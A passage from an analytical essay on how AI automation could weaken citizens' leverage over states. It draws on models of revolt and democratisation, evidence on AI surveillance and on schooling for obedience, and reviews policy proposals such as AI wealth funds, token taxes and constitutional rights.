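If revolt is rarely possible, the elite can prevent it only by extending the vote. If revolt is possible in more than about 58% of years, transfers are enough, because the elite will have to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state early but became a full democracy only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote sooner.

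Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 electoral reform, told parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the next reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class also helped extend the vote, especially to women.

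Elites who feared revolt have sometimes shared wealth instead of extending the vote. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared communism. Neither became a democracy until much later.

Revolt is easier in the model than in reality. The model assumes that rebels can deny the spoils to anyone who stays at home, and it leaves out the possibility that everyone may wait for somebody else to start. Real rebels have to find each other and act together, which is where AI surveillance could hurt them most.

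### How AI changes the bargain

A strike, like a small revolt, threatens the elite with lost output. If people do all the work, a month-long general strike cuts the year's output by about 8%. If AI does 95% of the work and can carry on without human workers, the same strike cuts output by about 0.4%. Strikers would keep their power only if the economy couldn't run without their 5%, as might be true of the crews at power stations that supply data centres. But a state could buy off those crews and ignore everybody else. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) mentions a similar strategy in Mexico in the 1930s, where the ruling party gave land to small groups of peasants who supported it.

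The same paper considers elites who pay for an army instead of sharing power if the army costs them less than democratic taxes would. In the example, each member of the elite would keep 220 out of 300 under democracy, so each would pay up to 80 to prevent it, or 16% of national income in total. Few countries spend nearly that much on soldiers and police, so the expense alone can't explain why elites gave way. They also had to worry about whose side the soldiers would take. When French workers and peasants rioted in the early 1830s, some members of the National Guard joined them. Autonomous weapons could remove this worry and lower the cost.

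AI could also make elites more willing to pay for repression. Suppose AI does all the work, so that the poor earn nothing and each member of the elite has 500. Democratic taxes would now cost each of them 160, so the elite would pay up to 32% of national income to avoid those taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson reach the same conclusion more generally. They argue that elites share power when inequality is moderate but prefer repression when it is extreme, because they then have so much to lose.

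However, people with no income also have more reason to revolt. In the original example, a revolt was worthwhile only if at least 40% of the economy survived it. Someone with nothing would gain from any successful revolt. Even if only 10% of the economy survived, each poor person would get 12.5, more than the 7.6 the elite's promise would be worth if revolt were possible one year in ten. So in this model the elite still have to share unless AI makes revolt almost hopeless.

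The model leaves out the fear of being killed, which would keep many people from joining unrest. A modest basic income would dissuade more of them. A ruler who wanted only peace would therefore have a reason to provide that income but not to train people.

Elites used to gain from redistribution. In a version of the 2000 model where people can invest in skills, transfers let poor families do so, which makes the whole economy grow faster. The 2001 paper adds that education can protect democracy by raising poor people's incomes, because they then demand less redistribution and the rich have less reason to back a coup. A far-sighted elite could therefore fund schools instead of paying for welfare indefinitely, but only if skills still raise pay.

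Elites can take the vote back through a coup. This spares the rich the taxes a democracy would impose, but it disrupts the economy while it happens. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that coups are therefore more attractive in recessions, when there is less output to lose, and give Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 as examples. If data centres kept running during a coup, its backers would lose little even in a good year.

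Taxes on AI could add to the danger. In the 2001 model, voters choose higher taxes when taxation does less economic damage, as with natural resources, and this gives the rich more to gain from a coup. Taxes on land or monopoly profits are attractive because they, too, do little damage. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) argues that people whose wealth can move abroad accept democracy more easily because they have less to fear from voters. A country whose AI firms could easily escape its taxes might therefore have a safer democracy but less money to spend.

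### Facial recognition and protest in China

Local governments in China already use AI against unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combines news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

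They used the weather to test whether this worked, because some kinds of weather make protests more likely and officials can't control it. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Spending driven by fear of unrest also helped fund the AI industry. The companies that won the contracts increased their software output by roughly half over the next two years, partly with products for commercial customers.

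News reports miss a lot of unrest in a country that censors its press. Places that bought more cameras may also have hired more police or become stricter in other ways. And reducing local protests doesn't necessarily make revolution impossible. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that AI makes repression easier. The technology it covers mostly helped human officers decide whom to arrest, and later systems could do more of the police work themselves.

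AI can help protesters too. Boix notes that digital technology has broken the hold of large media companies over information and made it easier for opponents of authoritarian governments to organise. Whether AI helps protesters or the government more probably depends on who owns the systems. If a group plans a march using an AI service that the government can read, the police can respond to the march more easily.

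### Schools built to teach obedience

In most countries, mass primary schooling came before democracy, although Acemoglu and Robinson describe mass education in Britain as one result of giving more people the vote. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) covers 109 countries over 200 years and finds that democratisation had little or no effect on primary schooling on average. Central governments typically began to regulate primary schools about a century before their countries first became democratic. Ten years before that transition, more than two-thirds of children were already in primary school.

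Voters brought about an expansion of primary schooling where most people still had no access to it, but only about a quarter of new democracies were in that position. In the others, secondary schooling expanded instead. That makes sense if politicians respond to the typical voter, who in those countries already had a primary school nearby but not a secondary one.

Paglayan argues that many autocrats wanted schools to teach obedience, though some wanted better workers or soldiers. Frederick II of Prussia made school compulsory in the countryside in 1763, after peasant revolts in the 1740s and 1750s. He wanted children to learn enough religion and morality to keep them from stealing and murdering, but worried that if they learned too much they would leave for the cities to become clerks. In France, riots in the early 1830s led to an 1833 law that required towns to maintain a primary school.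 Enrolment rose from 32% in 1832 to 71% by 1848.

In 1857 and 1858 Chile's president, Manuel Montt, barely mentioned primary schools in his annual speeches to Congress. In 1859 rebels from the mining province of Atacama started a civil war and nearly overwhelmed the government's forces. A month after defeating the rebels, Montt told Congress that the masses' ignorance and bad habits threatened public order and that its most urgent task was to create a national school system. Congress passed a law to do so in 1860.

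The government then concentrated its new schools in Atacama. It did much less in neighbouring Coquimbo, where the rebels had lost quickly. Coquimbo had a similar mining economy, so a wish for better miners doesn't explain the difference. The schools don't look like a concession either, because the rebels had wanted the Church out of politics and the new curriculum required Catholic doctrine.

Civil wars under undemocratic governments in Europe and Latin America raised primary enrolment by an estimated 11 percentage points within 20 years, from about 20% before the war. This estimate is based on 12 wars, and other upheavals at the same time may have contributed to the increase.

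Paglayan's evidence challenges the military explanation for mass schooling. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's book, explains that school systems more often grew out of efforts to suppress dissent at home than to rally people against a foreign enemy. The Cato Institute's review, *Raised to Obey*, calls the historical evidence powerful but argues that Paglayan may go too far in blaming indoctrination for what happens in schools today. The evidence also concerns rulers' aims, and schools may not have made people obedient. Sultan Said of Oman kept his subjects out of school because he expected education to make them disobedient.

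If Paglayan is right, a state could keep its schools long after it stopped needing workers. Those schools might teach loyalty and good behaviour, with just enough reading to follow instructions. This wouldn't count as investing in citizens, because the aim wouldn't be to make them more capable. It also wouldn't require universities, which nineteenth-century governments mostly reserved for the upper classes. Enrolment figures could look healthy throughout. Even now, the average number of years young people in a country spend in school has almost no correlation with how well its students do at mathematics.

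Rulers who build schools to prevent revolt need them only while revolt is possible. Schools also take a long time to reduce that risk, since a six-year-old won't be old enough to join an uprising for another decade. A government that could watch every adult, or influence them through the AI systems they talk to all day, might not want to wait. Still, an insecure government would probably want both schools and surveillance, and lessons in obedience would be cheap if AI did the teaching.

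### Pensioners as a counterexample

Rich democracies already support large numbers of people whose work they don't need. They spend 8.8% of GDP on pensions, nearly twice what they spend on education. Most pensioners have no job, so they can't strike, and few could add much to an uprising. Pensions have grown anyway, in large part because pensioners vote. If states looked after only the people who were useful to them, pensions would be among the first things they cut.

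The vote is probably the best argument against the pessimistic view that states will neglect their citizens once AI can do their work. If AI took everyone's job, people of working age would be in roughly the same position as today's pensioners, but with far more votes. Supporting them would be expensive but possible. If pensioners are about a fifth of the population, paying everyone today's average pension would take about 44% of GDP, or about 15% if AI tripled GDP.

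The pessimists can reply that pensioners vote in states that workers fund. Workers accept the cost because their parents need pensions and they expect to draw one themselves. They also tend to think pensioners have earned the money through a lifetime of contributions. The owner of a data centre might have none of these reasons to support a healthy 30-year-old who has never had a job.

This reply isn't strong by itself, because some oil states pay for generous support without taxing many workers. The more serious problem is that the vote depends on workers to protect it. A government that cancelled elections to avoid paying pensions would today face strikes, and perhaps disobedience from soldiers and civil servants. Pensioners benefit from this protection without providing much of it. If AI did all those jobs, people would still have the vote but would no longer have the power to defend it.

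Laws and habits might be enough to defend democracy for a long time. Boix argues that economic growth makes the rich more tolerant of democracy, because an extra dollar matters less as their incomes rise. An owner whose income had grown tenfold could pay a 40% tax and still have six times as much as before. In the decades after the Second World War, 75% of countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9% in the poorest two-fifths. Nobody has seen a democracy whose citizens had no leverage except their votes, but a rich country with a long democratic history seems the most likely place for one to survive.

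Even a secure democracy might not share wealth equally. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy has no uniform effect on inequality after taxes, because it changes both redistribution and the structure of the economy. People who control most of a country's wealth can also influence elections without abolishing them.

### What older voters want

Older electorates also give some idea of how people might vote when schooling no longer raises their pay. In *Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education*, Poterba (1997) compared American states over about three decades and found that they tended to spend less per schoolchild as the elderly share of their population grew, especially where the old and the young mostly belonged to different racial groups.

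The effect seems weaker at the local level. *Education Spending in an Aging America* (Harris, Evans and Schwab, 2001) found from school district data that older residents reduced spending only modestly. A likely reason is that good local schools raise house prices, so older homeowners benefit from schools that they and their children no longer use. If AI made schooling useless for earning a living, buyers might pay less to live near a good school, and older homeowners would then have less reason to support school spending.

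National budgets fit this pattern only loosely, since education spending has lagged partly because there are fewer children to teach. A preference for cash transfers over primary schools among poor Brazilian voters also suggests that age isn't the only reason people favour support over investment.

An electorate living on a basic income would differ from one made up of pensioners, because many voters would have young children. Parents might want good teachers even if employers didn't need educated workers, and they would probably still want somewhere for their children to spend the day. So voters might keep funding primary schools but not engineering degrees or job training. They would have little reason to accept a smaller basic income to fund courses that didn't raise anyone's wages.

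### States that can run without people

The danger discussed so far comes from an elite that chooses to stop sharing. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how citizens could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. People influence the state deliberately when they vote or protest, but they also influence it because it can't function without them. The paper argues that this second kind of influence may matter more. It is hard to notice because every state so far has needed its people.

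Apart from taxes, the paper describes two things that citizens provide:

- **Security.** Police and soldiers come from the population. A government that harms their families too badly risks a coup, or may find that nobody defends it against one. Individual officers can also refuse orders.
- **Law and administration.** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply rules, and other people can question them. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, these might become so complicated that citizens couldn't follow them without AI of their own.

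Governments would have good reasons to replace people in all these roles. AI can work around the clock, a rival state may already be using it, and an AI official doesn't take bribes or build a faction. Each change could improve life for a while by reducing crime and speeding up services. Elections might continue as before, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. In the paper's worst case, the state comes to treat people as a security risk or a source of delay, and removes them from its decisions altogether.

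Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in either direction. The state can protect people's place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The resulting laws then help them replace more workers.

The argument may overstate how much human officials protect people. Human soldiers and civil servants have carried out massacres and deportations, often without much resistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states staffed by humans have done terrible things, but points out that they eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. The risk of collapse limits how badly a state can treat people, but still leaves room for severe abuse.

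Another reply is that citizens would have AI too. If AI systems reliably did what their users asked, an ordinary voter could ask one to read a 5,000-page bill and explain who would lose from it, and legislators could use AI to check the ministries. Citizens would be better informed than ever, but AI wouldn't give them any way to force a government to listen, and the government would probably have better AI than they did. The paper also warns that when people use AI to review AI decisions, they come to depend on yet more AI.

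Voters could also reject each step, for example by insisting on human judges and police officers even if these were slower and more expensive. Rivalry between states makes this harder, but a country doesn't need to match its rivals in everything, and human courts would use only a small part of a very rich economy's output. Voters would have to see the danger in time, though, which seems doubtful if the early changes mostly brought safer streets and shorter queues.

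### Who would notice in time

Boix is more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues about advanced democracies, because elections reward politicians who respond to new problems. Voters' demands would depend on how far automation goes. If AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, politics may divide those workers and the owners of capital from everyone else. Education could then reduce the conflict by moving more people into skilled jobs, if there were enough of them. Under full automation, the division would be between owners and everyone else, and education could not move people from one group to the other.

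In 2021 Boix thought the first outcome more likely. That now looks much less certain, since AI agents can already do much skilled work, such as programming. If skilled workers lose their jobs too, the losers will include lawyers, managers and others who know how to organise and lobby. Their involvement could create a powerful coalition in favour of generous support, at least while they still have savings and connections.

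Boix expects poorer countries to be in more danger. Many hoped to grow rich by exporting goods made with cheap labour, but robots could make it cheaper to build factories near customers in rich countries. Poorer countries could then lose the growth and rising equality that usually help democracy last. Where elections are weak or don't exist, voters can't correct this, and surveillance may cost governments less than welfare.

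*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models disagree widely about which occupations are vulnerable to AI. This may be why public opinion remains unsettled. Many people fear for their own jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall effect. Because AI requires expensive computing, it has concentrated capital in the technology sector and given the sector a stronger interest in influencing its regulators. The paper warns that the combined effects on workers and capital could strain democracy unless governments gradually introduce policies to counter them.

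An older survey suggests that workers may respond slowly because many don't expect AI to affect them personally. In a 2023 Pew Research Center report cited by Carvalho, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job. People who feel safe have little reason to strike or change their vote. If they wait until AI has replaced them, they will still be able to vote, but a strike will cause little disruption.

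## Arrangements meant to keep states dependent on their citizens

Citizens may still have the vote when AI takes over most jobs, but they may have little power left to defend it. Several proposals would act before then. Some aim to keep human work valuable, so that states still need it and have their own reason to invest in citizens. Others would give citizens a share of AI wealth or bind governments by law. These measures would mostly protect support for citizens rather than investment in them, and only while somebody could make the government keep its promises.

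### AI that makes workers more valuable

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that AI could help workers, as earlier machines did, if companies used it to extend what people can do. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and airlines hired more pilots because so many more people wanted to fly. If companies use AI to copy people instead, workers lose both pay and bargaining power, and a later government could easily end any redistribution they lived on.

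Taxes currently favour replacing workers, because governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Brynjolfsson points out that in 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

Taxing workers and AI equally would change firms' decisions when the two cost about the same. Suppose an accountant costs a firm $100,000 and an AI service that does the same work costs $90,000. A 12% tax on the service would save the job. If the service cost $1,000, the tax would have to be 9,900% to close the gap, and a country that imposed it would give up most of the benefit of cheap AI.

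Governments could also pay for research into AI that supports expertise, as the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose. Johnson takes as his model the $1 million prize that DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered for a self-driving car in 2004, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026). The prize shows that a small sum can steer a technology, but the industry it spurred, which now includes Waymo, develops cars that replace drivers.

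The historical evidence for this approach comes from machines that could do only part of what people do. Brynjolfsson cites a 2018 study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task. AI has improved too much since then for that finding to be reassuring.

### Drago and Laine's programme

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine build a whole programme around keeping people useful. It has three parts:

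- **Avert.** Governments fund defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI. Otherwise a disaster could persuade them to put all advanced AI under central control, which Drago and Laine consider the likeliest way to trigger the curse.
- **Diffuse.** Developers build tools that people direct, and cheap models that small firms can adapt to what they know about their own trade. Later, everyone has a personal AI that earns money on their behalf, and the state taxes the person.
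- **Democratise.** Governments reform campaign finance, fight corruption and speed up courts and legislatures, while citizens use AI to track lobbying.

They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or serving as company directors.

The most doubtful part is the idea that any technology can keep people economically necessary. Drago and Laine concede that it won't work for ever, but they want to gain some years for more people to acquire skills, data and businesses of their own, and for voters to organise. They argue against dismissing remedies because they are temporary, since people may later be wiser and have better AI to help them.

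Those years may be few. In 2025 Drago and Laine calculated that AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. They relied on a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI, that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would roughly halve that time.

Personal AI might also earn a few people a great deal and most people very little. If someone's AI does a customer's accounts with $10 of computing, a company could run a similar AI for $10 without that person. Competition would then leave the owner with only the value that their own judgement or local knowledge added. Drago and Laine themselves expect AI tools to widen the gap between the most talented and everyone else. They propose more redistribution and a culture of noblesse oblige, which would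 again leave most people relying on the goodwill of the powerful.

Some historical evidence suggests that spreading a technology spreads power. The Intelligence Curse cites research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite who fought in chariots had it, and that elite ruled. Iron later armed whole infantries, and inequality fell. Cheap AI may not have the same effect, because every iron sword needed a soldier to carry it, whereas one owner can run thousands of copies of an AI system.

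The programme is also partly circular. Drago and Laine argue that good institutions won't last if states have no use for people, so they want to keep people useful. Once people are no longer useful, they would depend on what they owned, and ownership depends on institutions to enforce it. A ban on AI owning assets would help only a little, because a single family could own all the machines without violating the ban.

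### Citizens' shares in AI wealth

A share in AI companies would pay people whether or not anybody needed their work. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, published in June 2026, would take half the stock of every AI company with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. The fund would pay the public 5% of its average value each year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Sanders values the stake at $7 trillion, so each person would get about $1,000 a year, not $1,000 a month as in the headline. To pay everyone $20,000 a year, the fund would need about $136 trillion. The levy would also probably lower the companies' value, as Reason points out.

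Seven commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, would vote the government's shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards. The state would then control half of each company and receive a large income that didn't come from anyone's work. A fund like this could make citizens richer, but it could also make the government less dependent on them, like the government of an oil state.

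Sanders cites Alaska as a precedent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund and to let the state spend only the fund's income. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000.

Alaska's constitution protects the state's fund but not the dividend paid from it. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, and politicians now set the amount each year. Walker's successor won the 2018 election after promising to restore the full dividend, but legislators have kept paying less. A popular payment shrank this easily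 in a working democracy, so a similar one would be much less safe where voters had lost their power.

Norway's fund is far larger than Alaska's but pays no individual dividends. The finance ministry sets its strategy and the central bank manages it. A political guideline limits annual transfers to the national budget to roughly the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3%, though governments can exceed this in a recession. Norwegians benefit through public services, and parliament can spend the money on schools as easily as on pensions. That makes Norway's model better than Alaska's for investing in citizens, but it gives each citizen less of a personal claim to defend.

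Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, because courts would treat them as property. But people who needed cash might sell them. Drago and Laine recall how quickly a few oligarchs gained control of Russia's resources during its sudden move to a market economy. A ban would stop people from selling their shares, but a government could lift it.

### Token taxes

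Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on what customers pay for tokens, the small units of text that language models process. AI companies already bill many customers by the token. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries that import AI would also collect revenue, and a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

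A token tax would be difficult to enforce. A company could under-report its tokens or misstate which model it had used. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the count against their own records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount for that type of model, an idea they take from how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. For now, only this inspection would be reliable, because nobody has made the easier checks work. A firm that ran an open model on its own machines could escape the tax.

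The proposed tax also covers only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountant with AI would pay nothing, so the tax would raise money without protecting jobs. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, revenue per token would fall as AI got cheaper.

H.R. 10044, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would tax major AI companies to create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. While unemployment was 5% or less, the tax would be 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever raised more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise with unemployment. At 3%, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $1.5 billion, enough for 30,000 jobs that cost $50,000 each.

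With the automatic increase, Congress would not have to act in a crisis, but the increase might fail when people most needed it. The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If AI replaced workers permanently and they gave up looking, the rate could fall, and the tax would fall with it.

A token tax can pay for schools, but it gives the state no new reason to want educated citizens. A government that relied on it would mainly want people and companies to use more AI.

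### Rights to education or income

Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions should require governments to meet people's basic needs. Courts can sometimes enforce rights of this kind. Washington State's constitution makes the education of all children the state's "paramount duty", and in 2012 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature was spending too little on schools. The court began fining the state $100,000 a day in 2015 and closed the case only in 2018, after legislators had added billions of dollars in school funding.

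Legislators can also change a constitution. Brazil's constitution reserves 18% of federal tax revenue for education. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Congress passed an amendment that replaced this share with a minimum that rose only with inflation. The 18% rule returned only after a new budget law in 2023.

Even an unchanged constitution works only if officials obey the courts. Washington's legislators paid because they accepted the court's authority and faced elections. A government with AI police and administrators might ignore a ruling. It could also comply with a right to education very cheaply, by giving every child an AI tutor that taught little besides loyalty.

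### Competition policy and legislators chosen by lot

Carvalho wants competition authorities to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, which was to stop concentrated economic power from threatening democracy. Regulators now look mainly at prices and at each company's share of one market. Carvalho would also have them measure how much of the whole economy one person or organisation controls. In his example, somebody buys 51% of a $100 billion company, which buys 51% of ten $10 billion companies, each of which buys 51% of ten $1 billion companies. That person controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits.

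Competition between AI suppliers would make it harder for any of them to coerce a country, and customers could leave a supplier that served an authoritarian government. Carvalho accepts that competition wouldn't make anyone's labour necessary. He also expects AI companies to lobby heavily against a policy to promote competition, and thinks citizens may need one part of the elite to side with them against another.

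Carvalho's more unusual proposal is to choose some legislators and minor officials at random from the population. Ancient Athens filled councils and juries this way, and Ireland, France and Canada have used randomly chosen assemblies to discuss particular issues. Random selection usually leaves a legislature with less expertise. Carvalho thinks this will matter less once AI can supply expertise, while the danger that a small elite captures the government will matter more. Because randomly chosen legislators don't run for office, an elite can't gain influence over them by funding their campaigns.

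Lobbyists could still approach legislators chosen by lottery once they took their seats, and a newcomer who relied on AI to understand a bill would depend on whoever controlled the AI. The elected members could also abolish the lottery if it got in their way.

### Agreements between states

If rivalry pushes states to neglect their people, an international agreement could help by making neglect unprofitable for everyone.

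Most countries have already joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966. It commits them to free primary education and recognises a right to social security. But the UN committee that monitors compliance can only criticise governments, and the United States has never ratified the covenant.

A stronger agreement would need a penalty, such as a tariff on AI services from countries that spent less than an agreed minimum on their people. The United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of willing countries could resist such pressure over token taxes, since the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. They might also be able to resist it over a minimum for social spending, but a tariff would have little effect on a country whose AI economy needed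 few foreign customers. Drago and Laine hope AI will eventually make it easier for states to cooperate, but expect it to replace workers first.

### What lawmakers were considering by late 2026

None of the federal AI taxes or wealth funds described here had become law. In *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, Common Dreams called their chances a long shot while Republicans controlled the federal government. Similar proposals have come from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants a tax on the energy that data centres use, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has suggested a public wealth fund, according to Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options for every level of American government, including a tax on layoffs and equal tax rates for labour and capital.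 Under existing law, however, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to Ramzanali.

Parts of Drago and Laine's proposed ban on ownership by AI have advanced further in US state legislatures. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and a 2025 bill in Ohio would bar AI from owning property or running a company.

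In Congress, most of the ideas with support from both parties were about helping displaced workers. One bill would improve the tracking of AI layoffs and study rapid retraining. Another would refund 30% of what companies spend on AI training, up to $2,500 a year for each employee. Outside government, Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican, founded RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million for training and job programmes that will start in four states, according to AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). If AI eliminated 25 million American jobs in five years, the upper end of one consultancy's estimate, $500 million would come to $20 for each lost job.

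Transition assistance assumes that people will find other work. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes unemployment benefits that expand automatically when layoffs rise, and wage insurance that replaces some of the income older workers lose when they change jobs. Litan (2026) also proposes temporary protection in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Such schemes could preserve a lot of human capital if new jobs appear. If none do, the payments become permanent support, and the state has no more reason to continue them than to pay a basic income.

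The United States has a discouraging record of helping workers even after ordinary job losses. It created Trade Adjustment Assistance more than 60 years ago for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but the programme failed to reach many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that the help also strengthens organisations that can bargain for workers. Unions might then keep their political influence for some time after strikes stop being effective.

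### Whether to act before AI replaces workers

Carvalho argues for acting while people still don't know who will win from AI, because those who expect to win will later resist sharing the gains. Brynjolfsson points to free trade as a warning. Economists proposed letting trade grow and then compensating the people it harmed, but as the winners became more powerful, they went back on the compensation.

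The case for waiting is that nobody knows whether AI will replace workers on a large scale. Leicht and Ball, in *Betting on Humans*, point out that the early stages of mass replacement would look much like the job losses of an ordinary industrial revolution. They warn against job guarantees, compulsory reviews before layoffs and bans on automation, and cite research finding that strict job protection in Europe has made it harder for new firms to start and for workers to move to growing industries. If AI turned out to complement people, a country that had adopted these measures would have made itself poorer unnecessarily.

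Other safeguards cost much less. A safeguard costing 0.1% of GDP a year would cost a total of 2% of one year's GDP if AI replaced workers only after 20 years. If it then had a 10% chance of saving support worth 20% of GDP a year, its expected benefit would match that cost within one year. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* favours steps that would be useful in many futures, such as more money for community colleges.

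The cheapest safeguard is a law whose provisions apply only once some threshold is met, like the higher rates in H.R. 10044. Nobody benefits from such a law before then, so few people would notice if a later government repealed it. A small dividend that began now would cost more, but it would give millions of people a reason to defend it.

Starting a fund early also avoids a fight over money that governments already spend. Alaska received $900 million from an oil lease sale in 1969 and spent it within a few years. That experience helped persuade voters to create the permanent fund in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline from the state's largest field.
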